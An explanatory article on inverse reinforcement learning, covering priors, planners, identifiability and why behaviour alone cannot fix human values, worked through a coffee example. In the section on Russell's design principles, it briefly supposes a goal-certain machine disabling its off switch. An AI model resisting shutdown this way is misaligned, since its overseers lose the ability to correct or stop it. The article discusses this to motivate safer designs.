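# Starting assumptions about human values for inverse reinforcement learning

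## What inverse reinforcement learning does and what it must be given

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's values from its behaviour. The agent can be a person, an animal or another program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how good it is in itself, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function.

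The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Control engineers had worked on essentially the same problem since the 1960s, calling it inverse optimal control. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and gave three algorithms for it. The assumption that the behaviour is optimal has been a problem ever since, because people do not behave optimally.

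IRL is already used in robotics, route-finding in Google Maps, and self-driving cars, including cars on real roads in heavy traffic (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A program could instead copy behaviour directly, without a reward function, but even a slight change in the environment is likely to make copied behaviour useless, while the reward function carries over (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). For example, someone who knows why a driver takes a certain road can work out what the driver will do when that road closes.

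### Reward, policy, planner and prior

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), Russell gives the example of a robot that learns how much people value coffee by watching a typical person's morning routine. One such person, Ruth, might leave a warm bed at seven, cross a cold kitchen, wait for the machine and drink a cup of coffee.

Ruth's reward function might give 0 to staying in bed, −1 to the cold kitchen, −1 to the wait and +5 to the drinking. Each number is the reward for that moment alone. Her value function gives the total reward she can expect from a situation onwards, and researchers usually count later rewards for a little less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, entering the kitchen has a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 5 = 2.15, compared with 0 for staying in bed. So the kitchen is worth entering even though it is unpleasant in itself.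 A learner that confused reward with value would wrongly conclude that Ruth likes being in the cold kitchen.

Her policy is what she does in each situation, including rare ones. She brews coffee when there is some in the tin, walks to the café when the tin is empty, and stays in bed when she has a fever.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for whatever turns the reward function into the policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. A planner that looks several steps ahead gets Ruth out of bed, because 2.15 is more than 0. A planner that looks only at the next moment keeps her there, because the next moment is a cold kitchen at −1. The same rewards therefore lead to opposite behaviour. An observer who sees Ruth get up, and assumes she looks only at the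 next moment, has to conclude that she likes the kitchen at least as much as her bed.

IRL works backwards along this chain. The robot records Ruth's actions, computes how she would behave under each candidate reward function, and favours the candidates whose predictions fit the record. Computing her behaviour requires a planner. The robot cannot infer the planner from the record alone because, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove, for any reward function some planner would produce exactly the recorded behaviour.

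The robot also needs a list of candidate hypotheses and a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it has seen any behaviour.

### Bayes' rule and the two places where assumptions enter

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put these pieces together with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Write R for a candidate reward function:

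P(R given behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour given R) × P(R)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of R given the evidence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the learner computes the right-hand side for every candidate and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The output is therefore a spread of probabilities over many reward functions, whereas IRL systems in commercial use generally return a single best guess. Bajgar and colleagues object to the single guess because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited observation, and because real observation is always limited.

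Assumptions enter the formula at its two right-hand terms. P(behaviour given R), the likelihood, is the probability that a person with rewards R would act as this person did, and nobody can compute it without assuming a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann write the dependence out. The likelihood is a sum over all possible planners p:

P(behaviour given R) = Σ P(behaviour given R and p) × P(p)

The sum cannot be computed without P(p), the probability of each planner. Researchers are free to choose it, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that each model of the person yields a different likelihood but leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward, though not infallibly, and that the person's policy does not change over time. The second assumption lets them treat observations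 as independent and multiply their probabilities.

P(R) is the prior, which contains the assumptions about values themselves. Ramachandran and Amir recommend different priors for different problems: a flat one for a learner with no information, one that puts most rewards near zero when few things matter, and one that favours extremes when the task is to reach a goal. Many later papers use the flat prior. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does too, but notes that other priors could include knowledge about the domain or the particular person. A flat prior is also an assumption. If it is spread evenly between −5 and +5, it treats Ruth as equally likely to loathe or love coffee before any observations, which few people who know coffee drinkers would accept.

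### A worked example

Suppose Ruth has coffee, tea and cocoa on the shelf, and the robot considers two hypotheses about what she values. Under hypothesis A, she values coffee in particular and makes it on a given morning with probability 0.9. Under hypothesis B, she values any hot drink. She then makes coffee, tea or cocoa with probability 0.3 each, and goes without a drink with probability 0.1.

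On the first morning Ruth makes coffee. With equal priors of 0.5, hypothesis A scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Dividing A's score by the sum, 0.60, gives A a posterior of 0.75, so the robot is fairly confident that Ruth cares about coffee. If the robot had started with a prior of only 0.1 for A, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.27, and A's posterior would be 0.25. The robot would then be fairly confident, from the same observation, that she does not care about coffee.

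The table continues the calculation for a run of mornings on which Ruth makes coffee every time.

| Mornings of coffee | A starts at 0.5 | A starts at 0.1 | A starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |

Each coffee is three times as probable under A as under B, so it multiplies the odds on A by three. If the odds start even, two mornings raise them to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If they start at 1 to 9, reaching 0.9 takes four mornings. A prior of 0.01 would need seven mornings, and a prior of 0.001 would need nine. A poor prior therefore increases the number of observations needed, by roughly two for every tenfold error in this example, but enough evidence eventually overcomes it.

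Evidence can raise a small prior but not a prior of zero, because zero times anything is zero. Any hypothesis the designers never thought of has a prior of zero, even though nobody wrote the zero down. Perhaps Ruth gets up to spend a quarter of an hour with her husband, who makes coffee at seven, and she would drink whatever he drank. If that possibility is not on the robot's list, the robot will grow steadily surer of A, and no number of mornings will correct it. Russell makes a related point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* about assistance games, in which a robot works for a person whose goals it does not know. Theorists can show that such a robot does the person no harm on average, but only under assumptions about the bias of its prior and about the prior's "support", the set of hypotheses that start above zero.

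More observations also fail to correct mistakes about the planner. Suppose that Ruth makes coffee purely from habit, on nine mornings out of ten, whether A or B is true. Her coffee is then no evidence for either, and the probability of A should not change. A robot that still assumes a 0.3 probability of coffee under B will triple the odds of A each time she makes it. After ten coffees, it will treat A as about 59,000 times as likely as B. A more careful designer might allow a 0.2 probability that Ruth acts from habit and 0.8 that she chooses afresh each day. The probability of coffee under B is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, and one morning's coffee raises the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.68, rather than to 0.75 as it did for the first robot.

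### Where the question of starting assumptions came from

Interest in human values as the object of IRL owes much to three principles that Russell proposed for the design of intelligent machines in the Scientific American article. In paraphrase:

1. The machine's purpose is to realise human values as far as possible, and it has no purpose of its own.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those values are, and never becomes completely certain.
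3. The machine can learn about human values by observing the choices that people make.

Russell wants the machine to be uncertain about its goal so that it will let people switch it off. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. If it is unsure, it does better to leave the switch alone, because a person who reaches for it is probably preventing something that people do not want. Russell took the third principle from IRL, and he acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect their values. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he restated the principles with "preferences" in place of "values" and made human behaviour the ultimate source of information about those preferences.

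Bajgar and colleagues interpret Bayesian IRL as a way to implement the three principles. The prior expresses the machine's initial uncertainty, the observed behaviour is the evidence, and the posterior guides what the machine does. On this interpretation, the second principle is incomplete, because a machine counts as uncertain under any prior that does not put all its probability on one hypothesis. The worked example shows how differently two uncertain robots can respond to the same cup of coffee.

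Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, took up this gap. Gopal Sarma worked at Emory University's medical school and Nick Hay at the AI company Vicarious. After quoting Russell's principles, they remark that a machine of this kind "must begin with some very rough or approximate initial assumptions" about the values it is to learn. With more accurate assumptions, they argue, it might learn from fewer examples. This matters because the machine may be acting in the world while it learns, and any action based on a wrong guess can do damage. They illustrate this with a domestic robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious but has not yet learned what the pet means to the family, a case where missing a single example is enough to cause harm.

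The arithmetic of the two hypotheses supports the general claim, provided the better prior really is better, since a confident prior on the wrong hypothesis slows learning. Some experiments also support the claim, though none of them concern human values. Ramachandran and Amir generated simulated adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure while avoiding guards and traps. They gave one version of their learner a prior based on the domain knowledge that similar situations tend to have similar rewards (whether a door is locked hardly matters once the treasure is in hand). This version recovered the true rewards significantly more accurately than versions with uninformed priors. *Imitation learning with a value-based prior* (Schapire, 2007) likewise holds that accurate prior knowledge can reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs, but there the knowledge is about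 the correct behaviour, which the learner aims to imitate.

For human values somebody has to say what the domain knowledge is. Sarma and Hay propose to take it from the study of mammals. What people call human values, in their words, "can be informally decomposed" into three components:

- "mammalian values";
- "human cognition";
- "several millennia of human social and cultural evolution".

Sarma and Hay use "mammalian values" to mean the motives that go with seven emotional systems which, according to one account in neuroscience, all mammals share. They distinguish these from human values, and claim that much of what people call values came from human thought working on the older motives over a long history. They also claim that a machine could start with the older motives and learn the rest. Ruth's coffee shows what the three components would have to cover. Comfort and warmth are plausible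 mammalian motives, knowing that caffeine will keep her awake through a ten o'clock meeting is cognition, and drinking coffee at breakfast, where another household has soup, is a custom with a history. Sarma and Hay's own example of the cultural component is the norms and rituals of food preparation, which they note a child can learn without reliving the history behind them.

Two years later Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, offered a variant, again in three parts:

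- "Internal reward systems shared by all mammals", which are the same seven, with curiosity and the acquisition of skills as possible additions;
- "Internal reward systems with human-specific elaborations", such as family membership, group affiliation, storytelling and gift giving;
- "Products of human deliberation/cognition on our values", meaning the complex features that millennia of social and cultural evolution have produced, probably passed on by cultural inheritance.

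The 2016 version lists thinking and culture as separate components, while the 2018 version combines them in its last part. This makes room for a class of motives that are biological but specific to humans, which the 2016 version did not list separately. Ruth's wish to sit with her husband would probably belong in that class.

Sarma, Hay and Safron present the scheme as provisional. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) describes the original decomposition as "simply one possible framing of the problem", and the 2018 paper describes its own version as "possible (non-exclusive)". Neither version is yet a Bayesian prior. Sarma and Hay speak of "implicit priors" and leave the specifics of IRL for later work, so the decomposition includes no planner and names kinds of motive without assigning a probability to any reward function.

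## Finding out what behaviour alone leaves undecided

In the coffee example, the evidence eventually outweighed every prior above zero because the two hypotheses predicted different behaviour. Other hypotheses about a person's values predict exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of observation can distinguish between them. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited observation would single it out. Whether Ruth's reward function is identifiable depends on how many different circumstances the robot can watch her in and, more importantly, on what it already knows about her planner.

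### Rescaled rewards

Suppose a second robot doubles every number in Ruth's reward function and then adds 3. Each moment in bed is now worth 3, the cold kitchen 1, the wait 1 and the coffee 13. With the same discount of 0.9, three moments in bed bring 8.13, and getting up brings 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 13 = 12.43. The difference is 4.30, twice the old 2.15, so Ruth still gets up.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds generally. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which policies are optimal in any environment. An environment here means the situations, the available actions and where each action leads, without the rewards. Amin and Singh therefore rescale reward functions so that the worst situation scores 0 and the best scores 1. For example, subtracting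 1 from each of the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when they match on this scale, so the original units don't need to be identified.

Amin and Singh include one more case in the same category, that of a person who values nothing or values everything equally. Such a person has no reason to prefer any behaviour to another, and so might do exactly what Ruth does. A constant reward function fits every possible record of behaviour, so no experiment can rule it out. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise people who value nothing would have to misread some people who do value something. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to succeed only with people who value something, a small assumption that does not come from observation.

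### Rewards that one environment cannot separate

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In Amin and Singh's restatement, a policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every alternative action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one, P_π when the person takes their usual action and P_a when they take the alternative, a. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R converts rewards into values, assuming the person carries on as usual. The inequality therefore requires that, in every situation, the person's usual action is worth at least as much as doing a once and then going back to normal.

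If the bed is worth 0, the condition for Ruth's decision to leave it is k + 0.9w + 0.81d ≥ 0, where k, w and d are the rewards for the kitchen, the wait and the drink. The original numbers (−1, −1, 5) satisfy it. So do (0, 0, 1), for a woman who wants coffee and does not mind the cold, and (1, 0, 0), for a woman who likes standing in the kitchen and is indifferent to coffee. If somebody moves the machine to the bedroom, only the woman who likes the kitchen will still go there.

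Amin and Singh make the same point with a maze. An agent always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding. Or perhaps square y is rewarding too, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever that adds no steps. A maze with different walls shows that y matters. Another, in which x is eleven steps away and y is four, shows roughly how much. If the agent settles at y, and each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.8, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth.

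A person who makes random errors is in one respect more informative than one who always chooses the best action, because the frequency of each choice reveals something about its value. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL alongside the branch of economics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices. They show that, under the usual model of random error, the ratio between the frequencies of two actions gives the difference between their values, but not the rewards. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are thirty rewards to find, but the policy contains only twenty independent numbers because the three probabilities in each situation must sum to one.

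What remains open has a definite form, which researchers call potential shaping. The learner attaches a bonus h(s) to each situation s, pays it (discounted) for arriving there, and takes it back on leaving:

new reward = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ given s, a) − h(s)

Here β is the discount and p(s′ given s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. If the robot attaches a bonus of 2 to standing in the kitchen, going there earns a reward of −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, the wait that moves Ruth to the next state earns −1 − 2 = −3, and the drink still earns 5. The discounted total is 0.8 − 2.7 + 4.05 = 2.15, the same as before, and the robot cannot detect the change by observing her ordinary mornings.

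The difference between the original and altered rewards shows up when the environment changes. Suppose builders have shut the kitchen, so that setting off for it leads Ruth straight back to bed. Under the original rewards, the trip gives her a reward of −1 and she stays in bed. Under the altered rewards, it gives her 0.8, and the robot expects her to make the trip every morning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed environment and a noisy agent of this kind, potential shaping is the only remaining source of ambiguity, apart from rewards in cases the agent never meets.

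Economists often settle what behaviour leaves undecided by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation. One study in Rawat and Rust's survey, of readers of serialised fiction, set the reward for giving up the story at zero. In the example with thirty unknown rewards, an anchor in each situation supplies ten, and the behaviour then determines the other twenty. Rawat and Rust call this approach "far from innocuous". If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the record perfectly, but its predictions for a new environment can fail. They illustrate how little a perfect fit means by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its observed probability, which always fits because it only restates the record.

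Behaviour also depends on people's beliefs and patience, which makes their rewards harder to infer. Ruth may go to the kitchen because she loves coffee, or because she wrongly believes that her husband is there. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the reward is known, they can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that treated the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and inferred what the servers believed about the effect of serving in different directions.

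### What more environments can settle

If a person chooses optimally, experiments can remove all of this ambiguity except the choice of units and the constant reward. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can build any environment out of a given set of situations. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations, testing half the candidates against the other half at once, until only the best remains. The same procedure finds the worst. For each other situation, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble with probability α of the worst situation and 1 − α of the best. The experimenter adjusts α by repeated halving until the agent is indifferent, which fixes the situation's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations and of the precision wanted. About twenty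 are enough for a hundred situations and a precision of a hundredth.

Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control over anyone's surroundings. They also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Their best result with a single maze still had an error of more than 5 on some square. They prove that choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

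Later work requires much less. Rawat and Rust cite a proof from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that two environments can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for recovering the rewards from two experts who share them, and also covers experts who differ only in how heavily they discount the future.

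Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick from a fixed list of environments. The learner goes through the whole list until its estimate is rough but reliable, then requests demonstrations in the environments where it expects to learn most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The loss from acting on the learned rewards falls roughly as 1/n after n rounds, however long the list is. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. The guarantee assumes that the rewards are a weighted sum of features the learner already knows about, and that the expert is optimal apart from random error of a known size. If the learner assumes the wrong size, its results have an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

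In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume an optimal expert. Their learner watches several imperfect people who share the same rewards, and someone declares in advance the most reward each person could be losing. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within the declared limit. Adding a person never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if that person spends enough time in cases nobody visited before and has a tight enough limit. For example, if the earlier people covered 40 cases and the newcomer spends a fifth of the time outside them, the limit must be below 0.2/40 = 0.005, on a scale where the rewards for all cases add up to 1. Kim and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the right set of rewards even if nobody in the group is close to optimal, as long as the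 group's behaviour is varied enough. A constant reward always remains in the set. If a declared limit is too strict, the learner may discard the true rewards.

All of these guarantees need an assumption about the planner that comes from outside the data: that the person is optimal, optimal with errors of a known size, or within a specified distance of optimal.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without such a statement. They first assume that the learner has everything observation could supply, which is the person's complete policy and full knowledge of the environment. More environments would not help this learner, because one can treat a collection of environments as a single large one. The complete policy would then already include what Ruth would do in a different kitchen.

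The task is to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R such that p, applied to R, gives back the policy. Any R can meet this condition, because p can be a planner that produces Ruth's actual policy whatever rewards it receives. This p is compatible with Ruth loving coffee, hating coffee or loving stamps.

So a robot acting on Ruth's behalf cannot guarantee that it won't be badly wrong. Its regret is the reward that the best policy would have obtained for her, minus the reward that its own policy obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy has, under some reward function, a regret at least half as large as the greatest possible. To see why, take the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, together with its negative. Negation swaps the best and worst policies, so the robot's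 regrets under the two functions add up to the whole gap, and one of them must be at least half of it. For example, if the robot has to serve either coffee or tea, and each may be worth anything from −1 to +1, the greatest possible regret is 2. A robot that always serves coffee could have a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, which is the lowest limit any policy can guarantee.

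A natural objection is that a sensible learner would discard absurd explanations, such as a planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann examine three of the most absurd, which they call degenerate. For a person who eats when hungry and rests when tired, the table shows the reward that each explanation assigns to eating and to resting, and the resulting action.

| Planner | How it chooses | Hungry: eat / rest | Tired: eat / rest | Action when hungry | Action when tired |
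|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | highest immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | eat | rest |
| Anti-greedy | lowest immediate reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | eat | rest |
| Indifferent | fixed actions, whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | eat | rest |

The last two columns are the same in every row, so anyone who only wants to predict this person can use any row. The choice matters when a robot acts on the rewards. A robot using the greedy row brings food to the hungry. One using the anti-greedy row keeps food from the hungry and wakes the tired, because it assumes the person has always failed to get what they want. One using the indifferent row has no reason to prefer any action.

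The greedy row looks like common sense here only because the example contains no mistakes. If the same person, already full, kept eating from an open bag of crisps and regretted it, the greedy explanation would add a reward of 1 for eating crisps when full. It gives that reward to whatever the person does, so it implies that people never make mistakes, while the anti-greedy explanation implies that they make one at every step.

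### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result above remains a problem even when the learner has a prior that favours simplicity. Such a prior normally resolves the problems raised by results of this kind, which computer scientists call "no free lunch" theorems. Scientists likewise usually prefer the simplest of the many theories that fit their data.

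They measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in that program. The argument has two steps.

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
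2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the degenerate pairs with very little extra code. The greedy pair, for instance, needs a rule that pays 1 for the action in the policy and 0 for any other, plus a loop that finds the largest number. So no degenerate pair is much more complex than the policy.

As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for Ruth's policy takes 1,000,000 bits and each conversion takes 100. No compatible pair can then be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100, so they are within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair. If an account of Ruth that her friends would recognise took 10,000 bits more than the policy, the simplicity prior would make it less probable than a degenerate pair by a factor of at least 2 to the power 9,900.

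Reversing the rewards is even simpler. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that flips the sign of the rewards it receives and then does what p would do. If −p is given the reversed rewards −R, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour is unchanged. The description of (−p, −R) is therefore only about two minus signs longer than that of (p, R). So even if a learner found the right account of Ruth, simplicity would give it almost no reason to prefer that account to one in which her desires are all reversed and she is correspondingly bad at satisfying them.

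### How much of this is proved

The one-line result and the regret bound are theorems that do not depend on any measure of complexity. The theorems about simplicity hold only under a condition, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true account of Ruth is the single character "0" and every rival account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short, and leave it to intuition how short they must be. This condition seems mild, since a loop and a minus sign are short in any language that people use.

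Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is more complex than the degenerate ones. They cannot state this exactly, because "reasonable" now means "compatible with human judgements about rationality", which nobody has formalised. They remark that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem. Their argument is qualitative. A full account of a person has to include the size of every bias, and biases are oddly specific. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and between people within one culture, and a person may change their mind after hearing an argument. Choosing one account therefore adds information that the policy does not contain. They also note that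 philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for getting from behaviour to values. This is weaker evidence, since many problems that went unsolved for a long time turned out to have short solutions.

Even if the conjecture is false, a learner still cannot use simplicity to pick out the true account. If the true account is about as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity does not distinguish between them. The true account would have to be much simpler, and the two-step argument rules that out in any reasonable language.

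Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help either. Counting running time as well would not penalise the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair looks slower because it evaluates the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it and the remaining pair can be made nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, fails because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one can get around this rule by using the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in others, which allows the complexity to be divided between planner and reward function in whatever proportion the rule requires.

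### Normative assumptions

People routinely infer one another's preferences from behaviour, even though the theorems show that behaviour alone does not determine them. Someone who sees a friend miss a train concludes that he ran late, not that he dislikes travel, and other observers would mostly agree. The theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not get from observation. These "normative assumptions" concern which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot establish them. The inference seems sound, but it does not show that the shared assumptions are correct, and the cultural differences that Armstrong and Mindermann cite elsewhere in the same paper suggest that people share them only in part.

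The word "normative" alludes to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of this, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". But what Ruth values could be a plain fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't settle it. Questions about what ought to be arise when a machine treats the inferred rewards as its goal, and when somebody decides which of Ruth's actions to count as mistakes.

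For example, a company's program might show a man a manipulative advertisement and, when he buys the product, infer that he likes it. Perhaps he does, or perhaps the advertisement got past his judgement and the purchase is no evidence of what he values. Both explanations fit everything he does, before and after. Preferring the second explanation means assuming that his choices under that sort of pressure do not count. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the same ambiguity covers cases as extreme as coercive brain surgery.

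Looking inside a person can separate explanations that behaviour cannot, but it still requires assumptions of this kind. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Either she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants Bob, has concluded from his manner that he will win, and hopes to flatter him by losing. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, yet they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, one could tell them apart by reading the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below a half. This test works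 only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. Processes in a human brain have no labels, so somebody has to decide which of them to count as wanting.

### The two jobs of a starting assumption

The effect of a starting assumption depends on whether behaviour can correct it. Each coffee tripled the odds between the two hypotheses about Ruth's hot drinks, so a poor prior only delayed the robot by a few mornings. But every observation is equally probable under the pair (p, R) and its reverse (−p, −R), so nothing Ruth does changes the odds between them, and the prior alone determines the robot's odds. If the robot starts at even odds or at 99 to 1, it will still have those odds after a thousand mornings.

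More evidence can make some assumptions testable. An economist's assumed reward for an anchor action decides between reward functions that a single environment cannot separate, but behaviour in a second, sufficiently different environment could show that the assumption was wrong. Assumptions about rationality are harder to test this way, because the theorem holds even when the learner has seen behaviour in every environment.

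Sarma and Hay offer their list of mammalian motives mainly as a way to speed up learning. The list could do that if the planner is fixed and roughly correct. For example, if the robot already assumes that Ruth acts sensibly apart from random slips, a prior that favours warmth, food and company will let it learn her values from fewer mornings of observation.

A list could also help rule out some of the possibilities that behaviour leaves open, if it includes whether each thing is good or bad as well as which things matter. "Food matters to mammals" is consistent with both an appetite for food and an aversion to it. "Food is good for a hungry mammal" rules out the anti-greedy and indifferent rows of the table, at least for eating, which behaviour alone could never do.

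The robot could even use the list to learn about the planner, much as the known reward for winning a game of tennis revealed what the servers believed. Suppose it starts at even odds between a sensible planner, which takes the better option nine times in ten, and a reversed planner, which takes it one time in ten. If the robot is certain that food is good for the hungry and sees Ruth eat on three occasions when she is hungry, the odds on the sensible planner rise to 729 to 1. It can then take her drinking coffee as a sign that she likes it. Without the list, her behaviour would fit a reversed planner and a dislike of food and coffee just as well as a sensible planner and a liking for both.

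This works only if Ruth has one planner for both food and coffee. If the planner can vary, it can be sensible about food and reversed about coffee, and the robot again cannot learn from her coffee drinking whether she likes coffee. A varying planner is plausible, since the same bias seems to affect people more over chocolate than over wine. With an unrestricted planner, a list of motives settles the items on it, but the robot cannot learn the rest, which on Sarma and Hay's own account includes most of what people call human values. Even the listed items are only partly settled. Food is on the list whether or not the person with the crisps is hungry, and the robot still needs an assumption about the planner before it can count the last handful as a mistake.

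## Choosing a model of how values lead to actions

Behaviour alone does not determine the planner, the model of how values lead to actions, so a designer has to choose one. The strictest choice is to assume that people never err, and the loosest is to have a program learn the planner from data. A looser planner describes people better, but it also lets more reward functions fit the same behaviour.

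### Perfect rationality

A perfectly rational person always takes the action with the highest value. The earliest IRL algorithms assumed this. Under that assumption, each action rules out every reward function that would have made another action better, so watching Ruth for a few mornings can eliminate most of the candidates.

Suppose a robot assumes that Ruth is perfectly rational. She prefers coffee, but one morning she reaches for the wrong tin and makes tea. A perfectly rational person with her true rewards would never do that, so the robot permanently rules those rewards out. If she goes on making coffee on most days and tea on a few, the only remaining hypotheses are those on which she likes the two drinks equally. A designer can recognise this failure when no candidate fits the record, or when the ones that fit make the person indifferent between options even though she plainly prefers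 one.

Even a person who never makes mistakes reveals little about her second choices. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that two reward functions can share the same best policy but rank all the other policies differently. A robot that sees only Ruth's best behaviour learns that she prefers coffee, but not whether it should bring her tea or cocoa when the coffee runs out.

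### Noisy rationality

Most IRL systems assume instead that people choose better options more often, with random errors. The usual formula is

P(a given s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Dividing by the sum over all available actions gives probabilities, as in Bayes' rule. For Ruth in bed, getting up has a value of 2.15 and staying put has a value of 0.

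| β | Probability that Ruth gets up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.998 |

At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. A mistake now lowers the probability of the true hypothesis without reducing it to zero. The formula also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which seems right for most people most of the time. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, say that noisy rationality has been very successful in applications, though they think researchers have begun to reach its limits.

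A wrong guess about β does little harm if the person's β is the same in every situation. Only the product of β and value affects the probabilities, so a robot that assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 2 will infer rewards twice too large but get every comparison right. Skalse and Abate state the general result that, when β is constant, no error in it, however large, changes how the inferred rewards rank policies. But if Ruth is half asleep at breakfast (β = 0.5) and alert at lunch (β = 1), a robot that assumes one β for the whole day will conclude that she cares half as much about breakfast, relative to lunch, as she really does.

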